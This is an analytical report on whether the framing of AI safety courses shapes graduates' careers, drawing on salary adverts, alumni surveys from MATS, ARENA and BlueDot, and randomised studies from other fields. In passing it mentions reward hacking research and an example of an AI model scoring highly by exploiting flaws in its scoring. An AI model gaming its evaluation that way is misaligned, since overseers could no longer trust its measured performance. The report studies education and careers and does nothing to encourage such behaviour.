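| Evaluation | AI Security Institute, London | £85,000–£95,000 expected |
| Evaluation | NIST, Washington or San Francisco | $120,579–$195,200 |
| Assurance | Waymo, Kirkland (Washington state) | $196,000–$248,000 |
| Assurance, senior | Waymo, Mountain View (California) | $241,000–$297,000 |
| Assurance | BSI, remote, if based in the Netherlands | €81,600–€102,000 |
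| Standards | National Physical Laboratory, Teddington | From £69,654 |

The two London research posts, at Anthropic and AISI, make the clearest comparison. Anthropic's minimum salary is 2.6 times the most that AISI expects to pay, and AISI's generous pension contribution, worth about £12,800 a year at that grade, is far too small to make up the difference. The work is similar enough that one person could do either job, since the AISI team studies reward hacking and works directly with safety teams at the AI companies. Someone who ends up at AISI may prefer public service or may not have had an offer from Anthropic, and either reason could explain the outcome without any influence from a course syllabus.

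The American adverts make it hard to rank the job families by pay. The lowest pay Waymo advertises for a safety engineer is slightly above the highest NIST advertises for an evaluator. In these adverts, pay depends at least as much on whether the employer is private or public as on the type of safety work. The adverts are too few, and too varied in seniority, to show typical pay for a whole job family.

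Demand can also change faster than courses do. According to Segye Ilbo, LinkedIn said hiring demand for AI safety jobs, a category that includes policy and product work as well as research, had risen 91% in a year. Two students could take the same course a year apart and face quite different job markets.

Pay alone can't determine where people work, or nearly everyone would be at Anthropic or OpenAI. Most people never get to choose between the salaries in the table, because other rules exclude them first.

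### Passports and years of experience

The NIST post is open only to US citizens. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and sponsor their visas, but its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. They can qualify through Commonwealth citizenship, the right to remain in Britain indefinitely, EU settled status or a few other routes, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

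If a Canadian and a Brazilian who have never lived in Britain take the same governance course, their nationalities would still steer them towards different kinds of job at AISI. The Canadian meets the nationality rule for a policy job, while the Brazilian probably doesn't but could still apply to test models.

Security vetting narrows the choice further. Some AISI roles need checks that usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, or ten for the highest level. Because of vetting, AISI largely restricted one research post on chemical and biological risks to UK nationals.

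Location matters even to people with the right passport. AISI wants the researchers on its model-testing team in the office three days a week. Anthropic prefers candidates for its San Francisco alignment post to live in the Bay Area. It sponsors visas, but can't do so for every role or candidate. A safety engineer with children at school in Derby may turn down both jobs for reasons unrelated to how she thinks about AI.

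Employers also look for experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. Eleven adverts stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. Anthropic's job board, which the snapshot kept separate because most of its jobs aren't in safety, had a similar share of early-career openings.

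The 6% figure probably underestimates the share of jobs that beginners could get. A job counted as open to them only if its title included a word like "junior" or "fellow", or if the advert asked for two years' experience or less. The AISI research post would fail both tests, although the institute says the post is open to a range of experience levels. But organisations fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so the true mix of jobs may be even more senior than the advertised one. The sample also leaves out every organisation without a public feed of its vacancies.

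A shortage of junior jobs affects students who already have jobs and recent graduates differently. Most people on York's MSc have a job to return to. A recent graduate who has finished a free online course on alignment may have no realistic chance of a job at an AI company, and so may apply for fellowships or take whatever safety work is available.

### Framing that works through who applies

Defenders of framing can accept nearly all of this evidence about admissions and still disagree about what caused it. A course's framing can change who enrolls, because it shapes the title, the description and often the list of jobs that applicants read before choosing. Someone who reads York's list of naval and automotive engineers learns what sort of person the MSc is for. SAINTS goes further by requiring applicants to describe their own interests in terms of its themes.

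Some of a course's entry rules may also follow from its framing. York wants its MSc students to learn from safety professionals in other industries, and they work through case studies in groups of six to eight. This group work goes much better if members have seen a real system go wrong. A course on training and testing models has less reason to require years in industry, so its students will tend to be younger and freer to move.

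If the analysis is right, MATS's question about AI risks can also support either side. On the selection view, mentors choose people who already hold certain beliefs. But some applicants probably got those beliefs from an earlier course, so that course's framing could affect admission to the next programme, even though the number of activities on someone's form predicts almost nothing.

This reply is convincing about who takes a course, but less so about careers. Suppose York renamed its MSc "AI Safety" without changing the teaching. Younger people interested in language models would apply, and a few years later the course's graduates would be working for different employers. But they might all have ended up in the same jobs if they had taken another course. The new name would change careers only if it also attracted people who were undecided or had never thought of working in safety.

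### Separating framing from prior interest

The easiest useful evidence to collect is a record of what people wanted before they saw the course. SAINTS opens its next competition in November or December 2026, and it could ask applicants which jobs they had in mind a year earlier and what else they are applying for. If nearly all of them already wanted assurance or regulatory work, the title mostly attracts people who were already interested. However, people's memories of their plans are unreliable, and applicants have a reason to sound committed.

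Thomas-Walters proposes that AI safety fellowships compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, using the scores they already hold, and check 18 months later who works full-time in the field. Both groups chose to apply, so their prior interest should be similar, and a gap in their later jobs would point to the effect of attending. The comparison wouldn't show how a programme's title affects who applies, because both groups responded to the same title. Thomas-Walters found no such comparison from any of the 17 programmes she audited.

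Testing the effect of a course's title requires an experiment that varies the advert. A university could write two honest descriptions of one course that covers both kinds of material, one opening with hazards in a hospital and the other with an AI model that gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It would randomly assign 10,000 similar people to receive one description or the other, 5,000 each, and later find out what all of them were doing, including those who never applied.

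Suppose 100 people enrol from each group, and 60 of those who saw the hospital advert end up working in assurance, against 20 of those who saw the other. If 400 people in each full group of 5,000 work in assurance, this large difference arose only because the adverts changed which of them took the course. If the totals are 440 and 400, the hospital advert may have brought 40 more people into the field. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about one time in seven, so a convincing test would need several courses to run the experiment together.

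## Where graduates are known to have gone

The experiment with two adverts would require finding out what every participant was doing years later. Few AI safety courses have managed this even for their graduates. Most figures come from the courses themselves, which have an interest in good results and don't all count the same things.

MATS has published the most about where its graduates went. ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London for people who want to do technical alignment work, surveys all participants on the last day. BlueDot has given totals for its 2022 cohort, but no breakdown by role. The Safe and Trusted AI CDT (STAI CDT), a doctoral centre at King's College London and Imperial College London, has had graduates since 2023. STAI CDT (2026) describes six who came back to talk to current students. The University of York publishes testimonials for its safety MSc. The official survey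 of British graduates covers every university, including York, and HESA's *88% of 2022/23 graduates in work or further study* gives one year's results. The last row of the table is a doctoral centre in Edinburgh unrelated to AI safety, included because AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* shows what a small programme can publish.

| Programme | Date | People covered | Response rate | Who counted | What they recorded about role and employer |
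|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey | 2024 | 72 | 46% | MATS | Broad type of work |
| MATS statement on pre-2025 alumni | 2025 | Not given | Not given | MATS | Some employers' names, no roles |
| MATS survey | Q3 2025 | 123, with 106 analysed | Not given | MATS, with an unsigned analysis | Type of employer, no roles |
| ARENA 7.0 | February 2026 | 29 | 100% | ARENA | Stage of job search |
| ARENA 8.0 | June 2026 | 26 | 100% | ARENA | Stage of job search |
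| STAI CDT | 2023–2026 | 7 | No survey | The centre | A sentence or two on each person |
| York, safety MSc | Undated | A few testimonials | No survey | York | Job title or employer |
| York, SAINTS | – | No graduates yet | – | – | – |
| All UK graduates (HESA) | 2022/23 leavers | 358,045 | 39% | HESA | Type of employment, by university and by subject |
| Biomedical AI, Edinburgh (AI4BI CDT) | Autumn 2025 | Not given | Not given | The centre | Sector, and some employers' names |

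### Why employer and role need separate codes

Most rows give some information about a graduate's employer or role, but not both. A list of employers would group an evaluator at Anthropic with the company's alignment researchers, while a list of roles would group her with the evaluators at AISI without showing that she works for the company whose models she tests.

Suppose a course has ten graduates, and someone has coded both things for each of them:

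| Role | At an AI company | Anywhere else |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 2 | 2 |
| Policy | 1 | 0 |
| Building commercial models | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the ten graduates do alignment research at an AI company. A course that recorded only employers would report that 60% of its graduates went to AI companies, and one that recorded only roles would report that 40% went into alignment research. Either figure alone would seem to be decent support for the idea that agent-centric courses produce alignment researchers for AI companies.

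A graduate's job can fit several categories. Richard Willis, a student at the King's and Imperial centre, took a research post on a project called "Evaluating the Cooperative Behaviour of Systems of Generative Agents", according to STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025). AISI funds the project and an academic at King's leads it, so his job could correctly be recorded as academia, government-funded safety work or evaluation. A careful record would therefore include the funder too. It would also base the role on a description of the work, because a "research scientist" might work on alignment, evaluation or building commercial models.

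### What MATS has counted

Seventy-two alumni, 46% of those asked, responded to MATS's 2024 survey. Of these, 49% were working on alignment or control and another 29% were doing research independently. A few had gone into pretraining, the stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. A list of graduates' employers could leave out the independent researchers, who may not have one, and would not distinguish someone doing pretraining at an AI company from a colleague on its safety team.

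The first two groups make up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people. But MATS must have asked about 157 people, so it had confirmed this kind of work for only 36% of those it asked. If everyone who didn't reply was also doing it, the share would be 90%. People who have left the field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, so the real figure is likely below 78%, though nobody outside MATS can say by how much.

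In a 2025 advert for its ninth programme, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security, but it didn't explain how it got the figure. The 80% figure is close to the 78% figure, but it covers a broader category, and the two may be based on some of the same replies, so neither confirms the other.

According to the advert, more than 200 alumni are also at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, RAND, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. This is the best available evidence that graduates of an agent-centric programme go into several kinds of job, since METR and Apollo test models and RAND does policy research. But the advert gives only a combined total for these organisations "and more", so the three AI companies could account for 50 of these people or 150. Founders are also hard to classify. Of the pre-2025 alumni,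 10% had co-founded start-ups that were still active, including Apollo, and anyone sorting alumni by type of job would have to decide whether the founder of a model-testing company belongs under evaluation or management.

The survey from the third quarter of 2025 included direct questions about employers, so it should be more useful. The only published account of it is *C8 — Where do MATS alumni go?*, a page in the same unsigned set of analyses as the MATS scoring weights. This page calls for even more caution than the weights because its conclusions don't match its table.

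In the table, between 83% and 100% of each of the nine groups of alumni work at an AI safety organisation, but the conclusions underneath give the range as "50–80%+". Multiplying each group's percentage by its size gives 101 of 106 people (95%) at an AI safety organisation and 86 (81%) at a "frontier lab", so at least 81 people would have to be in both columns. The analyst could have counted a safety team at Anthropic as both, but an error in the coding seems more likely, because four in five respondents would still have to work at a frontier AI company, a year after 29% of respondents to the previous survey were researching on their own.

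Timing is also a problem, because about a third of the 106 came from the eighth cohort and had barely finished, if they had finished at all. MATS reported that 75 of the 98 people on that programme were staying for a six-month extension. If the survey counted the extension as work at an AI safety organisation, the 95% includes people who were still at MATS.

The survey also asked alumni what MATS had done for them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Yet the author concludes that connections and CVs dominate, with skills behind. The author may have added up the last three categories, which total 75 mentions, though one person could have made several of them. The answers bear on whether courses influence careers through their content or their contacts, and alumni often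 mentioned both. However, the respondents chose to answer, and those who got good jobs probably remember the programme more fondly.

### What ARENA asks on the last day

ARENA gets an answer from every participant because it surveys them before they leave, but most don't have a new job by then.

At the end of the June 2026 round, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received or accepted the offers before the course began. Six more were in the middle of a hiring process, and ARENA attributes two of those processes directly to attending the course. Eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply later, and one intended to work where AI safety meets biosecurity. ARENA calls this "an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool", but the figures record intentions and six jobs that the course can't have led to. ARENA expects a fuller picture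 over the coming months.

Even fewer outcomes are known for the February round. According to ARENA, four of its 29 participants were in recruitment processes, 24 were applying or planning to, and one was already working part-time on alignment and didn't want to go full-time. Neither report lists the employers or kinds of role people were applying for. One earlier participant is named. Liza Tennant, from the fifth round, now does research at Google DeepMind and came back to speak in both 2026 rounds.

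The most frustrating gap is that ARENA doesn't report how students' career goals changed. In the June survey, 18 of the 26 said their goals had shifted at least partly during the course, four of them significantly. A shift could have been from interpretability to evaluation or from epidemiology to AI safety, and someone interested in framing would want to know which.

One week of the curriculum covers evaluating language models. By the end, participants rated their competence in it at 7.3 out of 10, above reinforcement learning and interpretability, which is some evidence that an agent-centric course can prepare people for evaluation jobs. But only one of the 26 named it as their favourite week, against nine for interpretability. Perhaps few of them want evaluation jobs, or perhaps the exercises were just worse, since participants complained that these were less polished than in earlier weeks.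 People also take the jobs they can get, whatever their favourite subject. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave a careers talk in both rounds, and someone from AISI gave one in February.

### The graduates of the King's and Imperial centre

STAI CDT, Britain's older doctoral centre, still lists eleven people from its first cohort and their research topics, but not where they went. The centre took its first students in 2019, so it should be the easiest place to find graduates with several years of work behind them.

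STAI CDT's framing also fits neither side. It considers an AI system safe when there is some assurance that the system behaves correctly, and favours methods that can prove this from an explicit model. Its interest in guarantees is closer to York, but its attention to the AI system itself is closer to an alignment course. Individual students chose their own topics regardless of this framing. In the first cohort, two chose projects on value alignment (getting AI agents to act in line with human values), and another worked on how a learning agent can explore safely.

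News items on the centre's website indicate what seven graduates did next. The first to finish, Patrick Henriksen, wrote his thesis on proving that neural networks cope with disturbed inputs, and joined Safe Intelligence, an Imperial spin-out working on the same problem (STAI CDT, 2023). Mackenzie Jorgensen went to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to study human oversight and governance, including whether certain interventions are legal (STAI CDT, 2025). Willis took his AISI-funded post. The other four spoke at the 2026 event, one about working in a start-up, one about a research project supported by ARIA, a British government research funder, and two about postdoctoral posts.

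Henriksen's job is probably closest to assurance, Jorgensen's to policy and Willis's to evaluation. These examples don't show that this framing spreads people across the field, because the centre chose whom to write about and whom to invite. Former students who stayed in research may also be more willing to speak at a PhD retreat than those with busy jobs at a bank. The first cohort had 11 students and the fifth had 20, according to STAI CDT, so seven people are a small part of everyone who has passed through.

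### York and the official statistics

There is very little data on safety-engineering graduates from the University of York, where one would expect to find it. The university lists career opportunities for its MSc but doesn't say how many graduates took up each one. Its testimonials include one from a clinical safety adviser at a health informatics directorate and one from Robert Palin of Jaguar Land Rover, who works in automotive safety and writes that he still often refers to his York notes.

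Both have the sort of assurance job that the framing view predicts. But York picked them to recommend the course, and it is unclear from either testimonial whether the graduate already had the same job before applying.

SAINTS will be a better test, but its first full-time students won't finish until around 2028.

Unlike the courses' own figures, the official Graduate Outcomes survey is run by people with no course to promote, who put the same questions to every graduate about 15 months after they finish. One of those questions, whether graduates are using what they learned, would suit AI safety courses well. Among the 2022/23 graduates, 65% agreed that they were, according to HESA.

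The Graduate Outcomes survey's published breakdowns are by university and by subject, so graduates of a specialist safety MSc are counted within a much larger group. Even a breakdown by course would cover very few people. Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes 2023-24* reports that 32% completed the latest survey. It adds that HESA's own research finds response bias isn't serious enough to prevent a sensible reading of the results, but that is much less reassuring for one course than for a whole country. If 20 people finished an MSc, six or seven would answer at that rate, and a single reply from someone who had moved to an AI company would change the result by about 15 percentage points.

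More fundamentally, Jisc's *Higher Education Graduate Outcomes Statistics* (2026) states that the survey covers universities and further education colleges. BlueDot, ARENA and MATS are neither, so the survey could in principle follow York's graduates for years without including the students of those programmes, with whom they need to be compared.

The Edinburgh centre's page shows that a small programme can report graduate destinations better without much effort. As of autumn 2025, 42% of its graduates were in industry, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. The page doesn't give the number of graduates, but 19 is the smallest that fits those percentages. But it doesn't list their roles either, so a chemist and a safety auditor at AstraZeneca would both count as industry.

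### Comparing the two framings

Published data are not yet enough to tell whether graduates' destinations differ by framing. The destinations named so far fit the looser version of the framing view, since MATS mentions organisations that work on frontier models and York mentions a carmaker and a health body. But the same names would appear if courses had no effect and people stayed in the fields they came from.

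It is also impossible to say how many graduates of agent-centric programmes work in evaluation or policy. Some clearly do, given the alumni at METR, Apollo and RAND. The 2024 MATS survey doesn't give an upper limit either. About 16 of its 72 respondents were outside the two main groups, but evaluators could easily have described their work as alignment or control and been counted in those groups.

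A fair comparison would look at graduates of both kinds of course the same length of time after they finished, code their roles and employers by the same rules, and record what they were doing before they enrolled. York's MSc and ARENA are poorly suited to this because their students have such different backgrounds. SAINTS and the King's and Imperial centre would match better, as both offer four-year, publicly funded British PhDs with plenty of industry contact. But neither is agent-centric, and both are small. If half of one centre's graduates went into assurance and a quarter of the other's did, each centre would need nearly 60 graduates for the usual statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a gap. At about twelve students a year, SAINTS will take five years to admit that many, and the last of them won't finish until about 2032.

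Some of the missing information would be much quicker to get. If MATS asked about both role and employer, it could publish a table that combines the two without naming anyone. ARENA could write to the 55 people from its two 2026 rounds a year after they left and ask what work they do and for whom. York could ask its MSc graduates what their job title was when they applied and what it is now.

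## Whether taking a course changes a career

Even a complete record of graduates' jobs would not show whether the course influenced their careers. That depends on what each student would have done without the course. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers have to compare the students with similar people who took a different course or none. Almost no such comparisons have been published for AI safety courses. Other fields have several, some of which were possible only because university timetabling happened to assign students at random.

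### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

The nearest equivalent in AI safety is BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 alignment course. BlueDot received 450 applications and made 342 offers. Its staff estimated from the CVs and career plans in the application forms that 18 of those 342 people were already working on AI safety. In 2024 they looked everyone up online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who were working on it more or less full-time, which is 36% of the cohort (BlueDot says 37%), up from 5%.

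BlueDot's staff reviewed what the 105 newcomers had written before the course and found that 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to get in. BlueDot claims only that the course helped these 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20, who make up 19% of the newcomers and 6% of the cohort, had planned a different career or had no career plan. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course.

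The course cost about £440 a student, or roughly £150,000 in total. If it changed the careers of all 20, each change cost about £7,500. BlueDot's post credits the course with "most of the 20" in one place but with all 20 in its conclusion. If "most" means 12, each change cost about £12,500. Both figures are well below one year's stipend for a PhD student at SAINTS, so the course might look like good value even on a much more pessimistic estimate.

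But the 20 could easily be too high. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the time of the survey, far more people had heard that AI might be dangerous, and there were more jobs for those who wanted to do something about it. Some people with no plans in early 2022 would have become interested without the course. BlueDot judged this partly from alumni's survey answers, but alumni can't know what they would have done without the course either. People who enjoyed a free course and now like their job may well give the course too much credit.

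BlueDot also had no reliable record in 2022 of who came to the sessions or did the reading, so some of the 20 may have attended once and then stopped coming. Including everyone who got an offer is the right way to measure the effect of offering a place, because it stops a course from leaving its failures out of the count. But without those records, nobody can check whether the people who changed careers had done the work.

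The figure could also be too low. Many people plan to enter a field and never manage it, and the course may have made the difference for some of the 85. If it did for only ten of them, the number of changed careers would rise by half.

BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 324 people who weren't working on AI safety at the start wanted to. If 200 did, then 43% of them entered the field, compared with 16% of the other 124, and prior intentions would be a strong predictor of who got in. The application forms contain the real figure.

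BlueDot could also have searched online in the same way for the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer, and used them as a rough comparison group. These applicants were probably weaker on average, so the most useful comparison would be with those who only just missed out, as Thomas-Walters proposes for fellowships. If many of them were also working on AI safety by 2024, the course would deserve less credit.

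Even a perfect version of this study would provide little evidence about framing, because it counts policy advisers, model testers and alignment researchers alike as people who entered the field, and it covers only one course with one framing. BlueDot has since replaced what it calls a static list of resources with more structured sessions, and expects its current courses to have more impact. That is plausible, but it also concerns how many people enter AI safety rather than what they do there.

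### How selection can look like steering

Comparing two framings would raise a different problem, because the students may arrive with different career plans. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a safety-engineering course and an agent-centric course have 100 students each. In the safety-engineering course, 80 students arrive intending to work in assurance, compared with 20 in the agent-centric course. Neither course changes anyone's mind. In both, 70% of the students who intended to work in assurance end up there, along with 10% of the others.

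| | Safety-engineering course | Agent-centric course |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to work in assurance | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, now in assurance (70%) | 56 | 14 |
| Had other plans | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, now in assurance (10%) | 2 | 8 |
| Total now in assurance | 58 | 22 |

The courses' websites could truthfully report that 58% of one group and 22% of the other went into assurance. The whole 36-percentage-point gap already existed when the students enrolled, but most readers would take it as strong evidence that framing steers careers.

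Even a large effect would also be hard to spot in these totals. Suppose the safety-engineering course doubled the share of students with other plans who went into assurance, from 10% to 20%. The course had only 20 such students, so the total number going into assurance would rise from 58 to 60.

Researchers can ask students about their plans when they arrive, then compare only those who gave the same answer. In this example, that would remove the bias if every answer were accurate, because students with the same intentions do equally well on both courses. In practice, some answers will be wrong. If one student in ten on each course gives the wrong answer, a gap of about 17 points remains between students who gave the same answer, and the courses cause none of it. Recording intentions is therefore well worth doing, but it isn't enough to show whether a course changes careers. Random assignment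 can show this, because it balances the two groups on average, even for intentions that nobody recorded.

### Students who didn't choose their subject

An example from the University of St Gallen in Switzerland shows how large this problem can be. First-year students there take nearly identical courses, but each also writes a substantial paper in business, economics or law before choosing a major. More students want business than can write in it, so some have to write in another field. The university's software selects them by the order in which they bid for places in discussion groups months earlier. Neither students nor officials knew this, so the selection was effectively random.

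In *Exposure to Academic Fields and College Major Choice*, Fricke, Grogger and Steinmayr studied 9,249 students who entered university between 2002 and 2012. Students who wrote a paper in economics were 13.5 percentage points more likely to major in it than those who wrote one in business, but most of the economics group had asked for that subject. The researchers then looked only at the 3,229 students who had ranked business first, economics second and law third. Among these, writing an economics paper raised the chance of majoring in economics by 2.7 percentage points, from a little over 5% to about 8%. If the paper affects other students to a similar degree, about four-fifths of the 13.5-point difference was due to selection.

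One assignment still had a real effect, and that effect depended on the topic. Fricke and colleagues sorted the economics papers into those on subjects the public associates with economics, such as monetary policy and public budgets, and those on less expected subjects, such as the environment. The unexpected topics raised the chance of majoring in economics by nearly four percentage points. The typical topics had no positive effect and may have put students off, but this finding is less certain because only about 80 to 120 students had such topics, depending on the definition.

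The researchers attribute this to students learning that the field was broader than they had thought. If the same applies to AI safety, a course should have more influence when it surprises people. An applicant who already expects to spend six weeks on deceptive models may not learn much from them about the jobs available, but a few hours on pharmacists and stale lab results might surprise them. A York engineer might be more surprised by the deceptive models. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by asking applicants what they expect AI safety to involve.

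At the United States Military Academy at West Point, even the timing of a course affected which major students chose. Second-year students have to take American politics, geography, economics and philosophy. The registrar assigns most of them, effectively at random, to take either politics and geography in the autumn and the other two in the spring, or the reverse. They must choose a major during a few weeks of that autumn semester. Patterson, Pope and Feudo (2023), in *Timing Matters*, compared 8,777 students who had one order or the other.

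Taking a course in the autumn instead of the spring raised the chance of choosing the matching major from about 2.6% to 5.5%. The effect was about five percentage points for economics and geography, but well under one for philosophy. Everyone eventually took all four courses, so the difference can't be due to what the courses contained. Students who had a bad time in the course also became more likely to choose its subject, as did those who had expressed an interest in it before college. Patterson and colleagues think the most likely reason is availability bias, the tendency to rate an option more highly because it comes easily to mind, though they can't rule out every alternative.

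The same economists also found that a 7:30 a.m. class made students about 10% less likely to major in its subject, according to the Maryland Population Research Center's *Pope on how majors get chosen*.

About half of the West Point effect had disappeared by graduation, when the gap was 1.4 points. It is surprising that so much remained, since students needed only two signatures to change their major. At St Gallen, the effect on students' major at graduation was 1.6 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the original 2.7.

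Both studies apply better to the undecided people who take BlueDot's courses than to York's MSc students. A BlueDot participant finishes with a list of fellowships to apply for while the material is fresh, much as a West Point cadet picks a major while attending economics lectures. An engineer who takes York's MSc and then returns to her employer has no such decision to make. The West Point results also suggest caution about surveys like ARENA's, in which participants report their career goals on the last day, when the course is most on their minds.

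However, a major is much easier to change than a career, because students can choose their major but need an employer to offer them a job. West Point graduates also owe the army five years of service whatever they studied, so their major hardly determines their first job. The St Gallen researchers add that economics is close to business and that a student of English might have been harder to influence. Alignment research and railway safety are further apart than economics and business, at least in the skills they need. But a whole course exposes students to a subject more than one paper does, so its effect could be larger.

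### From the classroom to real decisions

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes in California. The students were divided into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating meat is wrong and discussed it for 50 minutes. The other did the same with an article on giving to charity. Students in both groups could also watch a video.

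The researchers then obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The effect on opinions was larger, with 43% of the meat group agreeing that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The fall in meat purchases contradicted the prediction of one of the researchers, Schwitzgebel, who had expected any change to be too small to detect. His two co-authors had predicted a substantial fall.

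The change also seems to have lasted for at least the two months the researchers monitored. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* quotes them as finding no sign of a rebound in that time. In a follow-up with 730 students, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, the team tried to repeat the result and test whether a video of factory farms added to the effect.

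Of all these experiments, the 2020 study comes closest to varying a framing. Students on the same course got different accounts of which moral problem deserved their attention, and some acted on what they were told. But the assignment was less random than at West Point. The university could sort students into paired discussion groups roughly at random only in the spring term. The teaching assistants picked their own topic, and everyone who taught the meat groups was a vegetarian, as some of them told their students. Either the article or the example of a likeable vegetarian may have changed what students ate.

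AI safety courses have the same confusion built in, because their instructors and guests usually work on the problem they teach.

Changing careers also usually requires interviews and is hard to reverse, whereas a student can switch from burgers to falafel at will and switch back the next day. The study makes it quite believable that a framing changes what people care about and which talks they attend, but it provides much less evidence about whether they will change professions.

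Medicine is the best place to look for evidence on whether a course changes a career, since governments have spent decades trying to get more students to become family doctors. Tsigarides, Wingfield and Kulendran reviewed 11 studies of problem-based learning, in which small groups work through cases instead of sitting in lectures (*Does a PBL-based medical curriculum predispose training in specific career paths?*, 2017). Seven found no difference in the specialties graduates chose.

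That count overstates the evidence against an effect. One of the seven studies followed 120 graduates in New Mexico and found 79% of the problem-based group working at least partly in primary care, compared with 67% of the others. A 12-point gap would matter a great deal to a health service, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The largest study, with over 14,000 Canadian graduates, looked only at who wanted to train in pathology.

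Comparisons between different medical schools are even harder to interpret because their results conflict. In Australia, 57% of graduates from a problem-based school were in primary care or psychiatry, compared with 45% from a traditional one. In Canada, a smaller share of the problem-based school's graduates were in primary care, 46% compared with 56%. The Canadian researchers suspected that admissions explained their result, since a school with an unusual curriculum may attract or choose unusual students. Only one of the 11 studies adjusted statistically for such differences, though three others matched graduates on characteristics such as age.

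Harvard Medical School has better evidence, from a randomised trial. In 1985 and 1986, it randomly assigned students to either its traditional programme or a new one called the New Pathway (Moore and colleagues, 1990, *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Impact of the New Pathway Curriculum*). Tsigarides and colleagues report that 58% of New Pathway graduates chose primary care, compared with 45% of traditional graduates, a difference that could be due to chance. *Long-term outcomes of the new pathway program at Harvard medical school* (Peters and colleagues, 2000) describes interviews in 1998 with 50 graduates of each programme, eight or nine years after they finished. By then, 40% of the New Pathway group were in primary care or psychiatry, compared with 18% of the traditional group.

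This is the best evidence that what happens during a degree can change careers for years afterwards. But each group had only 50 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 39 points. The New Pathway was also a large change in students' lives. It kept the same small group of students and teachers together for three years, and any of those teachers could have influenced a student's choice of specialty. Problem-based learning is also only loosely related to framing, because it is a way of teaching, with no particular message about which medical problems matter most.

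The intensity of the training seems to matter. Pfarrwaller, Sommer and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Interventions to Increase the Proportion of Medical Students*, reviewed attempts in several countries to steer students towards primary care. Their review supports long programmes with several components, but isolated modules or clerkships (short periods of supervised work with patients) did not appear to be effective. They warn that most of the studies were of low quality. *Students’ intentions to practice primary care are associated with their motives* followed students over time and found that their own reasons for studying medicine were also associated with whether they intended to go into primary care.

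Adding one week of hazard analysis to an alignment course is therefore unlikely to have much effect on where its graduates work. The four-year SAINTS PhD is more likely to change its students' careers, but if it does, the reason could as easily be the programme's partners as its framing.

### A trial with two versions of one course

The organisers of an AI safety course could test its framing directly by randomly assigning people who have already applied to one of two versions that differ only in the teaching. The experiment with two adverts instead measures how a title affects who applies.

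BlueDot would be a good candidate to run it. Its courses are online and short, and it says it has automated most of the administration, including sorting people into groups. It also employs teaching fellows who lead five to ten courses each, so the same fellow could teach both versions, which would avoid the earlier problem with the vegetarian teaching assistants.

The advert would say that the course has two versions and that applicants can't choose between them. Applicants would name the job they most want to have in two years and say how sure they are. They would also list any jobs they had applied for in the past year, because past applications are harder to embellish than hopes. BlueDot would make its offers before assigning people to a version at random.

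One group could then do the safety-engineering version of the hospital assignment, and the other the agent-centric version. The length, guest speakers and suggested next steps should be the same for both groups, or the trial would measure the effect of contacts as well as framing. The trial would therefore miss any effect that a framing has through the partners and speakers it attracts. When the course ends, each group could receive the other version's materials.

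Two years later, researchers would look up every participant, including those who dropped out, and record role and employer separately. They shouldn't know which version of the course each person took, because deciding whether a job counts as assurance involves judgment. They should choose the main outcome before the trial starts, and it could sensibly be the share of participants working in assurance, standards or policy.

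The number of participants needed depends on how large an effect the organisers want to detect. The table gives the size of each group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Share in these jobs, agent-centric version | Share in these jobs, safety-engineering version | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 93 |
| 30% | 40% | 356 |
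| 30% | 35% | 1,377 |
| 12% | 16% | 1,181 |

Detecting a difference between 40% and 30% is a reasonable target, and 712 people is only about twice the size of BlueDot's 2022 cohort. But if researchers can't trace one person in five, each group has to start with 445. People who meet every week in a group of eight may also influence each other's plans, and even a slight influence could raise the total to about 1,000, or three cohorts of the 2022 size. Most of those people would have taken a course anyway, so the extra work is mainly preparing a second syllabus and tracing people.

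The 30% figure is a bigger difficulty. In BlueDot's 2022 cohort, only 36% were working on AI safety in any role two years on. If a third of them were in assurance, standards or policy, that would be 12% of the cohort, and an increase of the same proportion would take it to 16%. Detecting that increase would take more than three times as many people (see the last row). The organisers could pool several years of participants, or recruit engineers and civil servants, for whom such jobs are much more common. Recruiting them would be faster, but many will have settled careers, so a weak effect on them wouldn't rule out a stronger one on undecided students.

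Researchers could use the answers on the application form to look separately at people who were unsure of their plans, the group on whom the framing view most depends. They would have to commit to this analysis in advance and recruit enough undecided people, because with a subgroup of 100 they could detect only a very large effect.

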